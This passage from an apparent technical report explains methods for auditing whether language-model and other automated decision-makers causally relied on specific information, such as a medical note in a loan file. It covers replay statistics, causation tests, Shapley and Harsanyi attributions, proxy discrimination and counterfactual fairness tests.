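The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a difference of 10 points near a refusal rate of 50%, say 55% against 45%, the auditor needs about 390 replays per version. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes four times as many. With 200 replays per version, the smallest difference the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting is about 14 points, so the auditor could report "no effect" when the real effect is 10 points.

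### Whether this refusal needed the note

The applicant will probably want to know whether she would have got the loan without the note. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the relevant quantity the probability of necessity (PN). Here it is the probability that the model would not have refused without the note, given that the note was there and the model did refuse. Writing p₁ for the refusal rate with the note and p₀ for the rate with the neutral note, they prove that

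max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁.

With refusal rates of 0.74 and 0.52, the probability of necessity is between 30% and 65%. Counted the same way as in the earlier file with 90 and 80 refusals in 100 runs, between 44 and 96 of the 148 refusals depended on the note. Sampling error widens the range to roughly 18% to 77%.

If the note never causes an approval, the estimate is exactly the lower figure, 30%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It could fail for a note about medical leave, because the note might explain a few missed payments and so save some applicants from refusal.

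The lower bound on the probability that the note was pivotal exceeds 50% only if the refusal rate with the note is more than twice the rate without it. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often used this doubling of risk as a criterion for legal responsibility, and they call it conservative. The ratio here is only 1.4, and the range from 30% to 65% includes 50%, so these replays can't establish whether the note was probably pivotal.

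The bounds also require that nothing else differs systematically between runs with and without the note. A replay satisfies this because the auditor decides which version each run receives. Averages over other people's cases can be badly wrong for an individual, as an invented lawsuit in Tian and Pearl's paper shows. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with a drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which suggests that the drug was necessary for only 12.5% of the deaths among those who took it. Among patients free to choose, 2 in 1,000 users die, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users. Together, these figures imply that every user who died would have survived without the drug, because the terminally ill patients avoid it. The auditor should therefore replay the applicant's own file rather than apply an average effect from other applicants' files.

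### What fixing the random seed settles

Running more replays can't narrow the range between 30% and 65%, because it depends on how the software uses its random numbers. Suppose the screener gives a one-word verdict by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1. One version of the software refuses the file with the medical note when u is below 0.74, and the file with the neutral note when u is below 0.52. Of the refusals with the medical note, the 30% with u between 0.52 and 0.74 would have been approvals with the neutral note. A second version treats the medical note the same way, but refuses the file with the neutral note when u is above 0.48. In that version, the 65% of medical-note refusals with u below 0.48 would have been approvals. Both versions refuse the two files at the same rates, 74% and 52%, so replays with fresh randomness can't distinguish them.

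Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that what a model would have written after a change to the text depends on both its probabilities and its sampler, the part of the software that uses those probabilities to choose each word. They use the Gumbel-Max sampler, which adds an independent random number to the logarithm of each word's probability and picks the word with the highest total. To find the counterfactual output, they change the text and reuse the same random numbers.

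This sampler is stable, meaning that if the model produced a word and the change makes that word relatively more likely, the model produces it again. For a one-word verdict with two options, lowering the probability of refusal can therefore turn refusals into approvals but never the reverse, so the probability of necessity is 30%.

If the lender's software used this sampler and stored its random state, the auditor can rerun the verdict with the same random numbers and see whether it changes. If the auditor only assumes the sampler, the result depends heavily on that assumption. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) observes that counterfactuals of this kind always raise the probability of the word the model produced. In the loan case, the probability of refusal with the neutral note is 52% over fresh runs, but 70% once the auditor conditions on the original refusal.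 The assumption therefore gives the lender the most favourable answer that the replays allow. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to infer random numbers consistent with an existing text when nobody stored the originals, but this inference depends on the same assumed sampler.

Chatzi and colleagues point out that reusing a seed is not enough to match the random numbers word by word when the rerun starts from a different amount of text, so they store the generator's state for every word. Even then, their method can't fully align two answers of different lengths. If the model writes a paragraph of reasons before its verdict and the edited file leads to one extra word early on, the later random numbers are used for different parts of the sentence.

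Even with perfect alignment, one seed shows the result of only one draw. An unchanged verdict is weak evidence against causal reliance, since 70% of refusals would remain refusals after the edit under the stable sampler, even though the note raises the refusal rate by 22 points. A changed verdict may come from the way any edit disturbs the draw. To measure causal reliance, the auditor still needs many seeds, and may as well use the same ones for every version of the file. If nobody stored the original random state, the auditor can report the refusal rates and the bounds, but not what would have happened in the original run.

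### Average reliance over many decisions

A regulator may care less about one applicant than about how much a decision-maker relies on some kind of information in general. The decision-maker may also be a person, whom nobody can rerun. Vebman (2023), in *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest*, adapts a technique from machine learning that replaces a variable with noise. The analyst first fits a model that predicts decisions from the variable and the other recorded facts. The analyst then gives each case the variable's value from another case chosen at random, and measures how much worse the predictions become. With Y for the decision, X for the variable, Z for the other facts, f for the prediction model and X′ for the value from another case, the increase in average squared error is

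E[(Y − f(X′, Z))²] − E[(Y − f(X, Z))²].

If f is the best possible predictor, this is zero exactly when the average decision does not vary with X among cases with the same Z.

Vebman applied the measure to interruptions by 21 US Supreme Court Justices, using transcripts of oral arguments since 1982. The variables were the advocate's gender, the advocate's experience, and alignment, meaning whether the Justice later voted for the advocate's side. The measure compares these variables by the increase in prediction error. An ordinary regression can't directly compare the effect of gender with that of one more past appearance, because the units differ. By this measure, 11 Justices relied most on gender, seven on alignment and three on experience. But the effects of gender were modest. For 12 of the Justices, the estimated effect was less than one interruption per thousand words, compared with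 an overall average of 10.7.

These results come from past records, so they show causal reliance only if no unrecorded factor, such as style of argument, both differs between male and female advocates and affects interruptions. Some estimates were also negative, although the true quantity cannot be, and Vebman attributes this to errors in the fitted model. Random swaps, like deletion, can also create unnatural inputs, such as a 19-year-old applicant with thirty years of payment history. One alternative is to take the replacement value only from cases where the other facts are the same, but Vebman notes that this works poorly in small samples.

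Average reliance also depends on how common the information is. Suppose a medical note raises the refusal rate by 22 percentage points in every file that has one, and having a note is unrelated to the other facts in the file. If half of all files have a note, the measure comes to 0.024. If 2% do, it comes to 0.0019, about thirteen times smaller, though the disadvantage to each affected applicant is the same. A lender could therefore truthfully report very low average reliance on medical notes and still owe an individual applicant an answer about the effect of their note.

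### Explanations that search for a different outcome

A replay changes one item and tests whether the decision changes, whereas a counterfactual explanation starts with the desired outcome and searches for a change that would produce it. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan because her annual income was £30,000 and would have been offered one if it had been £45,000. They think the ideal explanation changes the inputs as little as possible. Different changes may each be enough, so one decision can have several true explanations. They often favour giving more than one, chosen partly by what the person can realistically change, because they want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time.

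When such an explanation names an item and the model is deterministic, rerunning the decision with that item changed would have produced a different outcome. An item's absence from the explanation shows very little about whether the decision depended on it. Suppose the applicant needs an income of £45,000 with the medical note in her file, but only £38,000 without it. The lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with £45,000, without mentioning that the note had raised the income she needed by £7,000. Even if removing the note would also have got her the loan, the lender could choose to give her only the explanation about income.

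## When several pieces of information would each have been enough

Suppose the applicant's file contains a missed payment as well as the medical note, and the screener refuses any file that contains either. An auditor who deletes only one of them and reruns the decision still gets a refusal, because the other remains. An auditor who edits one item at a time therefore finds no causal reliance on either, although the applicant would get the loan if both were deleted. This problem is called overdetermination, and lawyers, philosophers and game theorists have each proposed ways to handle it.

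### Five tests on one refusal

N = 1 if the file contains the note, M = 1 if it contains the missed payment, and R = 1 if the screener refuses. The screener's rule is R = max(N, M), and all three equal 1 in this case.

The but-for test sets one item to 0 and leaves the other at 1. Since max(0, 1) = max(1, 0) = 1, the refusal stands either way, so neither item passes the test and the refusal seems to have no cause.

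The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test is named for the phrase "necessary element of a sufficient set". *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) states the test in Wright's wording: a condition is a cause if it was necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. In symbols, N = 1 is a cause of R = 1 if some set S of conditions that actually held guarantees R = 1, but S without N = 1 does not. The set {N = 1} meets this requirement, so the note is a cause, and {M = 1} does the same for the missed payment. The applicant's telephone number is not a cause, because any set that guarantees refusal still guarantees it without the number.

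Judea Pearl and another computer scientist, Joseph Halpern, instead ask whether the outcome depends on the item once something else has changed. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews their definition, using a forest fire in which lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough. An item is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The item was present and the outcome occurred.
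2. For some setting of other variables, (a) changing the item changes the outcome, and (b) with the item left as it was, the outcome still occurs. Part (b) must hold even if only some of those other variables are changed, and even if steps between the item and the outcome are put back to their actual values.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

With M set to 0, R is 0 when N = 0 and 1 when N = 1, so the note is a cause. The missed payment is also a cause, by the same argument with the items swapped. Halpern also describes a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the item. Here k = 1, so each item has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In an election won 11–0, five other votes must change before any one vote matters, so each voter for the winner has a degree of 1/6.

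The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Let v(Z) be 1 if the screener refuses a file containing only the items in Z, and 0 otherwise. Add the items to an empty file one at a time, record how much each changes v, and average over all n! possible orders σ:

φ(i) = (1/n!) Σ_σ [v(items before i, and i) − v(items before i)].

Whichever of the note and the missed payment is added first changes v by 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each item's average change over the two orders is therefore 1/2.

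Harsanyi interactions keep the effect of a combination separate from the effects of its parts. For a set of items B,

I(B) = Σ_{Z⊆B} (−1)^(|B|−|Z|) v(Z).

The note alone has I = 1 − 0 = +1, and so does the missed payment. The pair has I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the second item adds nothing once the first is there. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members, so each item again gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

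It helps to compare this case with a screener that refuses only when both items are present, R = min(N, M).

| Test | Either item is enough | Both items are needed |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither is a cause | Both are causes |
| NESS | Both are causes | Both are causes |
| Halpern–Pearl | Both are causes, responsibility 1/2 each | Both are causes, responsibility 1 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
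| Harsanyi (note, payment, pair) | +1, +1, −1 | 0, 0, +1 |

An auditor who reports only Shapley values therefore doesn't show whether the rejection required both items or either alone would have been enough. This matters to the applicant because, if it required both, removing the note would have got her the loan.

A language model will rarely follow either rule exactly. Suppose it refuses 10% of the time with neither item, 90% with the note alone, 92% with the missed payment alone and 95% with both. Deleting only the note from the full file lowers the refusal rate by 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance with 200 replays per version. Deleting both items lowers it by 85 points. The Shapley values are 41.5 points for the note and 43.5 for the missed payment, and the interactions are +80 for the note, +82 for the missed payment and −77 for the pair. The auditor needs only four versions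 of the file to calculate these figures.

The NESS and Halpern–Pearl tests are harder to apply to a language model that samples its output, because they need a rule that fixes the outcome once the inputs are given. Halpern puts everything uncertain into background variables and treats the rest as deterministic. For a language model, the random numbers used in sampling would be background variables, so the auditor could apply the tests only to a single draw with known or assumed random numbers.

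### When one item ends the process before the other is read

Suppose the lender's software instead checks the payment history first. If there is a missed payment, it refuses the application and stops. Otherwise it sends the file to the model, which refuses if the file mentions medical leave. The applicant's file still contains both items, but the software stops before anything reads the note about medical leave. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because the missed payment produces the refusal before the note can.

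The new software approves files with neither item and refuses all others, as the old screener did. The but-for test, Shapley values and Harsanyi interactions use only the inputs and the resulting decisions, so they give the same results for both. The note's Shapley value is still 1/2, however many replays are run.

Halpern discusses the same difficulty with an example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. If the causal model includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws are causes, and this case is represented the same way as one in which the rocks arrive together. Separating the two cases requires extra variables for which rock hit the bottle.

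In the loan case, let C = 1 if the payment check refuses, and G = 1 if the model reads the note and refuses. C = M, G = 1 only if N = 1 and C = 0, and R = max(C, G). In the actual run, C = 1 and G = 0. To show that the note was a cause, the auditor would set M to 0, so that the note makes a difference. But part (b) of the definition also requires a refusal when G is returned to its actual value of 0. There is no refusal when M = 0 and G = 0, so the note is not a cause. The missed payment is a cause, because the refusal depends on it when the note is absent, and returning C and G to their actual values does not change the refusal. The but-for test would not have counted even the missed payment as a cause, since without it the model would have refused because of the note.

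The NESS test gives the same result if the auditor follows it step by step, because the note could have led to the refusal only if the model had read it, which it never did. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) defines a version of the NESS test on causal models and finds that it agrees with Halpern and Pearl's definition on every example in their paper.

The auditor learns that G = 0 from the execution trace, which shows that the software stopped after the payment check, because the lender's word is not enough. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that a possible cause counts as pre-empted only if there is independent evidence for it. So if the lender kept no trace, the auditor should treat the note as one of two sufficient causes. A trace doesn't help if a single call to a language model received both items,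 because it shows only that both went in.

### Measuring the influence of sets

Overdetermination is common in ordinary classifiers. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) trained a classifier on a standard dataset of personal attributes to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They then replaced each person's attributes one at a time with random values. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single attribute affected the result. An auditor who tested one attribute at a time would have told most of these people that none of their attributes mattered. This classifier is, however, much simpler than a language model reading a loan file.

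Their solution, Quantitative Input Influence (QII), is the source of much later work on auditing sets of inputs. An auditor first chooses a quantity of interest Q, such as one person's result or the gap in approval rates between two groups. The influence of a set of inputs S is the change in Q when random values replace all the inputs in S together:

ι(S) = Q(original inputs) − Q(inputs with S replaced).

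As in Vebman's measure, the random values come from other people's cases, which separates an input's influence from that of inputs correlated with it. In an invented example, a moving company's hiring software approves 20% of women. Giving every woman a random gender changes nothing, but giving each a random lifting ability raises the number approved, so the software relies on lifting ability and not on gender. The marginal influence of one input is what it adds to the influence of a set, ι(S with i) − ι(S), and QII uses the Shapley value to average this over sets.

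Datta and colleagues defend the Shapley value as the only average with three properties. Two inputs with the same effect in every combination get the same score. The scores add up to the total influence. And if an input's marginal influence for every set is at least as large in one system as in another, its score is also at least as large in that system. These properties are reasonable, but the score still doesn't answer the applicant's question, because a note can score 1/2 whether or not it was pivotal.

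*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with the earlier use of Shapley values to explain individual classifications. It praises QII for separating the question about influence from the method of estimating the answer, and it warns that an attribution has no meaning until the auditor specifies how inputs are changed. In the loan case, the same refusal by the same screener gets different attributions depending on that choice. If the auditor deletes items, each gets 1/2. Suppose instead that the auditor replaces them with values from random applicants, of whom 40% have a missed payment and, independently, 2% have a medical note. Replacing either item alone still changes nothing, while replacing both leads to approval with probability 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.588. Each item then gets about 0.29.

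### Sources that may not determine the decision

An item can also have no effect in the full file because another item overrides it. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, describe an agent asked to email a contract to Alice. Its context contains her address from a trusted directory, a stale address from memory, and an untrusted note naming other recipients. When the directory result is present, the agent may pick the right address whether or not the stale one is there. If the lookup fails, the stale address may determine where the contract goes. Deleting the stale address from the full context would not reveal this.

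To look for such cases, Liao and colleagues built 450 tasks in which a model chooses its next action. They wrote 250 themselves and adapted 200 from two existing benchmarks. Each task has eight removable pieces of context and three decisions to audit, namely which tool to call and the values of two of its arguments. They labelled every piece of context separately for each decision. A piece is valid if the rules authorise its source to determine that decision and it supports the correct answer. It is invalid if its source is unauthorised and it offers a competing answer. Most other material is neutral. The stale address, for example, is neutral for the decision to send an email and invalid for the choice of recipient.

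The main experiment adds one statement to the context and changes only a line that marks the statement's source as trusted or untrusted. Across five models and 6,750 pairs of prompts, the two versions led to different actions in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the correct answer and 1.7% when it supported that answer. The difference between these rates ranged from 0.2 to 8.7 percentage points across models.

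Most of these differences were improvements, so they are not error rates. When the statement competed with the correct answer, marking it as untrusted turned a wrong action into a right one in 4.0% of pairs and a right one into a wrong one in 1.2%. But the models discounted untrusted sources only partly, since adding a competing statement raised the error rate from 6.7% to 9.5% even when the statement was marked as untrusted. In the four models whose scores the researchers measured, such a statement lowered the log-odds of the correct answer by 1.10, which divides the odds by three for a one-token answer. Without an explicit policy on which sources to obey, the error rate with an untrusted competing statement rose to 14.9%.

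A further experiment tested the effect of removing valid evidence. For each valid item, the researchers compared the full context, a "mixed" context without that item, and a "clean" context without that item or any of the invalid ones. In 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, the model was right with the full context, wrong with the mixed one and right with the clean one. For example, a user had authorised two bags, but an old preference was for four. Qwen3-4B booked two bags with the full context, four when the user's authorisation was removed, and two when the old preference was removed too.

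This pattern is weak evidence that invalid items cause errors overall. The clean context removes all the invalid items at once, so comparing it with the mixed context can't show which one mattered. Deleting text can also change an answer for other reasons. In a check of different prompt wordings on Qwen3-4B, the error rate with the simplest wording was 27.4% in the mixed context and 27.3% in the clean one, so removing the invalid items must have made about as many correct answers wrong as it made wrong answers correct.

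Liao and colleagues also scored every subset of the eight items and calculated Harsanyi interactions. Averaged over fuller and emptier contexts, invalid items accounted for slightly more of the interaction strength than they did with shuffled labels (an excess of 0.027), but the excess disappeared near the full context (−0.004). A stricter control, which compared invalid items with others in the same competing role, reversed the sign of the excess, so the interactions may reflect competition between answers rather than a lack of authorisation. The loan case also depends on the starting point, since adding items to an empty file gives interactions of +1, +1 and −1, while deleting them from the full file gives 0, 0 and +1.

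The labels are open to dispute. Three outside annotators relabelled 300 of the 1,350 audited decisions. They agreed on the exact label 67.1% of the time (a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and on whether an item was invalid 85.4% of the time (a kappa of 0.63). Their consensus matched the researchers' labels for 78.9% of items. The pattern of interactions was the same with the consensus labels, but the researchers did not rerun the missing-evidence experiment with them.

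They acknowledge three other limits. The tasks deliberately mix authorised and unauthorised material, so the percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents go wrong. The source marker is a line of text, whereas a real agent receives information through separate tools and memory. Computing their scores requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't give.

### Dividing responsibility among several agents

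*AUDITA* applies actual causation to systems in which several agents or robots contribute to an accident. Each recorded message includes a signature, a list of the messages it acts on, and a statement of its intended effect. After an accident, the software first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, to handle pre-emption. It then grades the remaining commands with a later version of Halpern's definition, in which other variables may be held only at their actual values. Finally, it reruns the system without each proposed cause and reports that cause only if the risk of the outcome falls.

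Under this later definition, neither item in the original loan case is a cause alone, because the other stays in place and is enough by itself. The smallest cause is the pair, so each item again gets a grade of 1/2, which is one divided by the number of items in the pair. If the payment check had stopped the process, the software would first discard the note and then give the missed payment a grade of 1.

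The paper tests this on simulated accidents with known causal structures. In one accident, either of two commands would have been enough to cause it. In its "inert twin", the transcript is identical, but a lock stopped the second command before it had any physical effect. Methods that read only the transcript must give the same answer for both cases. *AUDITA* also uses the recorded state of the world, and it made no errors on either. It also identified no culprit in 300 accidents that nobody had caused, whereas language models used as judges always named one, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

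The perfect scores show that the software works as designed, but not that the definition is right, because the benchmark's correct answers use the same kind of responsibility grade that the software calculates. Those answers also depend on which agents had breached a duty. On failures of a real language-model pipeline solving maths problems, the paper reports an average error of 0.159 for the version of *AUDITA* that could run in practice, 0.223 for Shapley values and 0.589 for a language-model judge. Without its rules about duties, *AUDITA*'s error rose to 0.408, worse than Shapley values, so its advantage in this test comes more from those rules than from its causal analysis.

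An auditor should also be cautious about the step that discards commands, because it relies on the links that agents declare. If a language-model agent acted on one message but cited another, the software could discard a real cause before any replay tested it. The guarantees also assume that all influence passes through the recorded channel and that the system can be rerun exactly. On a benchmark of old logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of the software named the right agent 40.8% of the time, no better than the language-model judges.

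The paper also proves that a malicious agent can easily make an innocent agent's message a but-for cause of harm, by adopting the policy of doing harm only if it receives that message. In all 600 simulated attacks of this and a related kind, the innocent agent got the maximum grade of 1. *AUDITA* still cleared the innocent agents, because it finds an agent culpable only if the agent's own recorded conduct breached a duty.

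### The cost of testing every combination

A complete test of n items needs 2ⁿ versions of the file. Eight items make 256 versions, or 51,200 replays at 200 replays per version, and twenty items make more than a million versions. *AUDITA*'s running time roughly doubles with each additional candidate, from 0.92 seconds for eight to 62 seconds for fourteen. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) describes QII as computationally intensive both because each set needs its own estimate and because the auditor must then combine all the estimates.

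Auditors can sample instead. For the Shapley value, they draw random orders of the items and average the changes. For any probability in QII, the number of samples needed to be within ε of the true value, except with probability δ, is

ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

An error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 740 samples, however large the dataset is.

Another shortcut is to ignore interactions among more than three items, which reduces the number of versions for 16 items from 65,536 to 697. Liao and colleagues also tried screening 16 items down to eight before the full analysis. Testing items one at a time kept 78.6% of the invalid ones and required 101 versions in all. Testing pairs as well raised that share to 87.8% but required 193 versions.

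For a single disputed refusal, a sensible start is to delete each item in turn from the full file, and also to add each item alone to a file stripped of all of them. With twenty items this takes 42 versions, including the full and stripped files, and it catches both rules in the table. It can still miss an item if, for example, the screener refuses anyone with at least two of three weaknesses: a medical note, a short employment history and a recent move. If the applicant has all three, deleting any one still leaves a refusal, and adding any one to the stripped file still leaves an approval. To find the note's part in this refusal, the auditor has to delete or add it together with one of the other two.

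## Proxies and correlated information

Information can affect a decision even when it isn't in the file. Suppose the lender leaves race out of everything the model reads, but the file still gives the applicant's postcode. Where housing is segregated, race can often be inferred from a postcode, which makes the postcode a proxy for race. If the model refuses people from mostly Black neighbourhoods more often, race affects refusals even though an auditor would find no mention of it to delete.

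An item can also affect a decision only because it correlates with something legitimate. Perhaps the medical note raises the refusal rate because it mentions a pay cut, and the income field is out of date. The auditor can test this by adding a current payslip to both the file with the medical note and the one with a neutral note. If the gap between the two refusal rates closes, the model was probably using the note as a proxy for income. The payslip mustn't show an income so low that the model refuses almost everyone, since the gap would then close anyway. Even if the note was a proxy, the original refusal still relied on it, and the lender's rules may forbid that reliance.

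### Direct, mediated and spurious association

A small causal graph separates the ways in which race and refusal can be associated. Arrows run from race to financial history and postcode, and from each of these to the refusal. If the model receives race itself, perhaps in a photograph, another arrow runs directly from race to the refusal. Age has arrows to financial history, postcode and the refusal. A dashed line joins age to race, because racial groups can differ in average age without either variable causing the other.

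The association along the straight arrow is direct, and the association through history or postcode is mediated. The association through age is spurious. If one group is younger on average and the model refuses young people more often, that group will have a higher refusal rate even if race affects nothing in the file. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) uses a graph of this shape to audit résumé screeners. Education and experience replace financial history, and the proxies are name and address.

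Write H(a) for the financial history that the applicant would have had if her race were a, and L(a) for the postcode. D(a, h, l) is 1 if the model refuses someone with race a, history h and postcode l, and 0 otherwise. Changing race from a₀ to a₁ has a total effect of

E[D(a₁, H(a₁), L(a₁))] − E[D(a₀, H(a₀), L(a₀))]

and a direct effect of

E[D(a₁, H(a₀), L(a₀))] − E[D(a₀, H(a₀), L(a₀))].

The indirect effect, which passes through history and postcode, is the total effect minus the direct effect. Path-specific effects divide it by path. Suppose the model never receives race, so the direct effect is zero, and the refusal rate is 30% with the history and postcode that go with a₀. The rate is 38% if only the history changes, 36% if only the postcode changes, and 50% if both do. The history adds 8 points if it changes first and 14 if it changes second, an average of 11. The postcode adds 6 points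 if it changes first and 12 if it changes second, an average of 9. Yu and colleagues use this average over the two orders, which is the Shapley calculation applied to paths.

If the lender may use financial history but not postcodes, 9 of the 20 points are objectionable. That figure depends on how the auditor sorts the fields, and Yu and colleagues describe their own sorting as one plausible choice. It also depends on H(a) and L(a), which an auditor can't get from any replay. Yu and colleagues therefore generated 60,800 résumés from US population data, so that education, experience, names and places relate to race and gender roughly as they do in reality.

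Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a stricter standard for individuals in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). With D(a) short for D(a, H(a), L(a)), a model is counterfactually fair to an applicant of race a₁ if

P(D(a₁) = 1 | her file, a₁) = P(D(a₀) = 1 | her file, a₁).

The standard requires that an applicant's chance of refusal, given everything known about her, be the same as it would have been had her race been different. According to the paper, a total effect of zero is not enough, because it is an average in which harm to some people can cancel benefits to others. The standard also rules out effects of race through income, unless the auditor decides to allow that path.

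### Counterfactual situation testing

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, use this idea to build a test for individual complaints. In ordinary situation testing, an analyst finds past applicants who resemble the complainant, some from her own group and some from the other, and compares the two groups' refusal rates. Alvarez and Ruggieri change how the analyst chooses the second group. In their invented example, a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the account balance exceeds $225,000. The bank never sees gender, but in the simulated population women have lower salaries and balances because of their gender.

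1. **The causal model.** Being a woman lowers salary by $15,000 on average. The balance is 30% of salary plus other factors, with a further average reduction of $1,200 for women. (The reductions vary at random in the paper, but using the averages keeps the arithmetic simple.)
2. **The counterfactual applicant.** Take a woman with a salary of $90,000 and a balance of $26,000. Her total is $220,000, so the bank refuses. The analyst first works out the part of her finances that gender doesn't explain: $105,000 of salary, and 26,000 + 1,200 − 27,000 = $200 of balance. The analyst then sets gender to male and recalculates. The counterfactual man has a salary of $105,000 and a balance of $31,700, which gives a total of $263,500, so the bank would approve him.
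3. **The comparison groups.** The analyst finds the k women whose finances are closest to the complainant's and the k men whose finances are closest to the counterfactual man's. Ordinary situation testing would use the men closest to the complainant herself.
4. **The verdict.** Let p₁ be the share of these women whom the bank refused, and p₀ the share of these men. There is potential discrimination if p₁ − p₀ is above a chosen tolerance, here zero. The finding is statistically significant if p₁ − p₀ − 1.645√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)]/k} is above zero too.

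For one woman in the simulation, the bank refused 13 of 16 comparable women and none of 16 men, which gives a lower limit of 0.65 for the difference in refusal rates. For another, it refused all 16 women and 15 of the 16 men. The lower limit is then −0.04, so the difference isn't significant. The formula is unreliable when refusal rates are near 0% or 100%. If the bank refuses all the women and none of the men, for example, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even with groups this small.

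With 15 people in each group, the new method flagged 288 of the 1,712 women in the simulation, and ordinary situation testing flagged 55 of the same 288. The ordinary method misses many women because it compares them with men on similar salaries, whom the bank also refuses. Alvarez and Ruggieri then applied an invented admissions rule to real data on 21,790 law school applicants. For race, the new method flagged 256 people and the ordinary one flagged 33. For gender, they flagged 78 and 77. Only 8 non-white women were flagged in both of the separate tests for race and gender, but 130 were flagged when the combination was treated as a single attribute.

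The method can flag a woman even if her gender didn't cause the bank to refuse her a loan. In the loan simulation, it flags 420 women when the groups include the complainant and her counterfactual. The bank refused 376 of them but would have approved them had they been men. The paper's averages imply that the bank approved the other 44, so their flags are evidence about how it treats similar women.

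The bank in this example relies only on salary and balance, and gender affects the decision through them. If gender affects income, the test will therefore tend to flag lenders that use it, and Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that this can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy. They treat a flag as initial evidence, which the lender can answer by justifying its use of income. The result also depends on the causal model. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) argues that models with independent noise terms, the kind used here, often can't capture the correct counterfactuals.

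### Neutralising a list of proxies

An auditor without a causal model can edit the proxies directly. The two-query procedure in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* sets the listed attributes and proxies to the privileged group's values and leaves the qualifications unchanged. Each flag therefore corresponds to a specific edited application that got a different result.

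The paper's main test uses, as a stand-in for a hiring system, a classifier that its author trained on census data to predict high incomes. The procedure flagged 8.0% of 14,653 decisions, but only 0.90% were rejections that would have become offers to advance. The other flagged candidates had advanced and would have been rejected after the edit. One rejected candidate's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3. The explanation of this change is less exact than the flag because it comes from a simpler linear model of the scores. The contributions it lists from sex, age and race add up to 21.5 points of the 38.1-point change.

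Because the procedure misses unlisted proxies, correcting the decisions it flags may not remove a disparity. On the census data, reversing all the flagged decisions raised women's rate of advancing from 8% to 45% of men's rate. The paper attributes the remaining gap to features on the list of qualifications, such as education and hours worked, which are correlated with sex and race. But an auditor can't tell from the correlation alone whether a feature like education is a hidden proxy or a legitimate reason.

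### How much reliance the evidence warrants

In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) created a task that lets them calculate how much reliance on a proxy the evidence supports. A language model reads descriptions of two simulated patients and chooses which to prioritise. In the main version, each patient has twelve numerical fields. Eight always contribute to the patient's true risk. The other four are proxies, whose values tend to be higher in a hidden group, and the researchers decide whether these also contribute to risk. The prompt also contains 80 example patients with risk scores.

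To measure reliance, the researchers replace one patient's proxy values with those the patient would have had in the other group. They record how much this changes the model's rate of choosing that patient, averaged over 99 pairs shown in both orders. They make the same replacement for two references, the rule that generated the risks and a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 examples. The regression shows what a limited sample can support.

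The verdict is excess if the model's reliance is clearly above the reference and shortfall if it is clearly below. Otherwise Wu and Xiao report "no resolved difference". Warranted reliance should produce this verdict, but an imprecise test would too.

When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's reliance on them was zero on average, while the four models' reliance ranged from 21 to 29 percentage points. As the researchers made the proxies more predictive, the regression's reliance rose to 23 points, but the models' reliance barely changed. A slope of 1 would mean that a model's reliance changed as much as the regression's. The pooled slope for three of the models was 0.05 (90% interval −0.04 to 0.13). A repeated measurement of the fourth, GPT-5.6 Terra, gave a slope of 0.28.

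The size of a change can mislead an auditor, as the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash show. The model's reliance was 24 points when the proxies were useless, so almost all of it was excess. When the regression's reliance was 23 points, the model's was 21, close to what the evidence supports. An ordinary audit would report nearly the same result in both cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also under-relied on predictive proxies when the researchers named them as neighbourhood and occupation measures. Without examples, its reliance on them was 9.6 to 12.1 points below the true rule. When the same values were named as biomarkers, its reliance was 7.1 points above the true rule with twelve fields and not clearly different from it with six or eighteen. Training that discourages the use of neighbourhood and occupation information may explain part of the shortfall, but so may the meaning of the names, since a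 higher "community health index" suggests less need.

Wu and Xiao traced some of the excess to how the prompt displays a field. They grouped each useless proxy's values into four bands and labelled the bands either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes.

| Model | Reliance with raw numbers | With ordered levels | With arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
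| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
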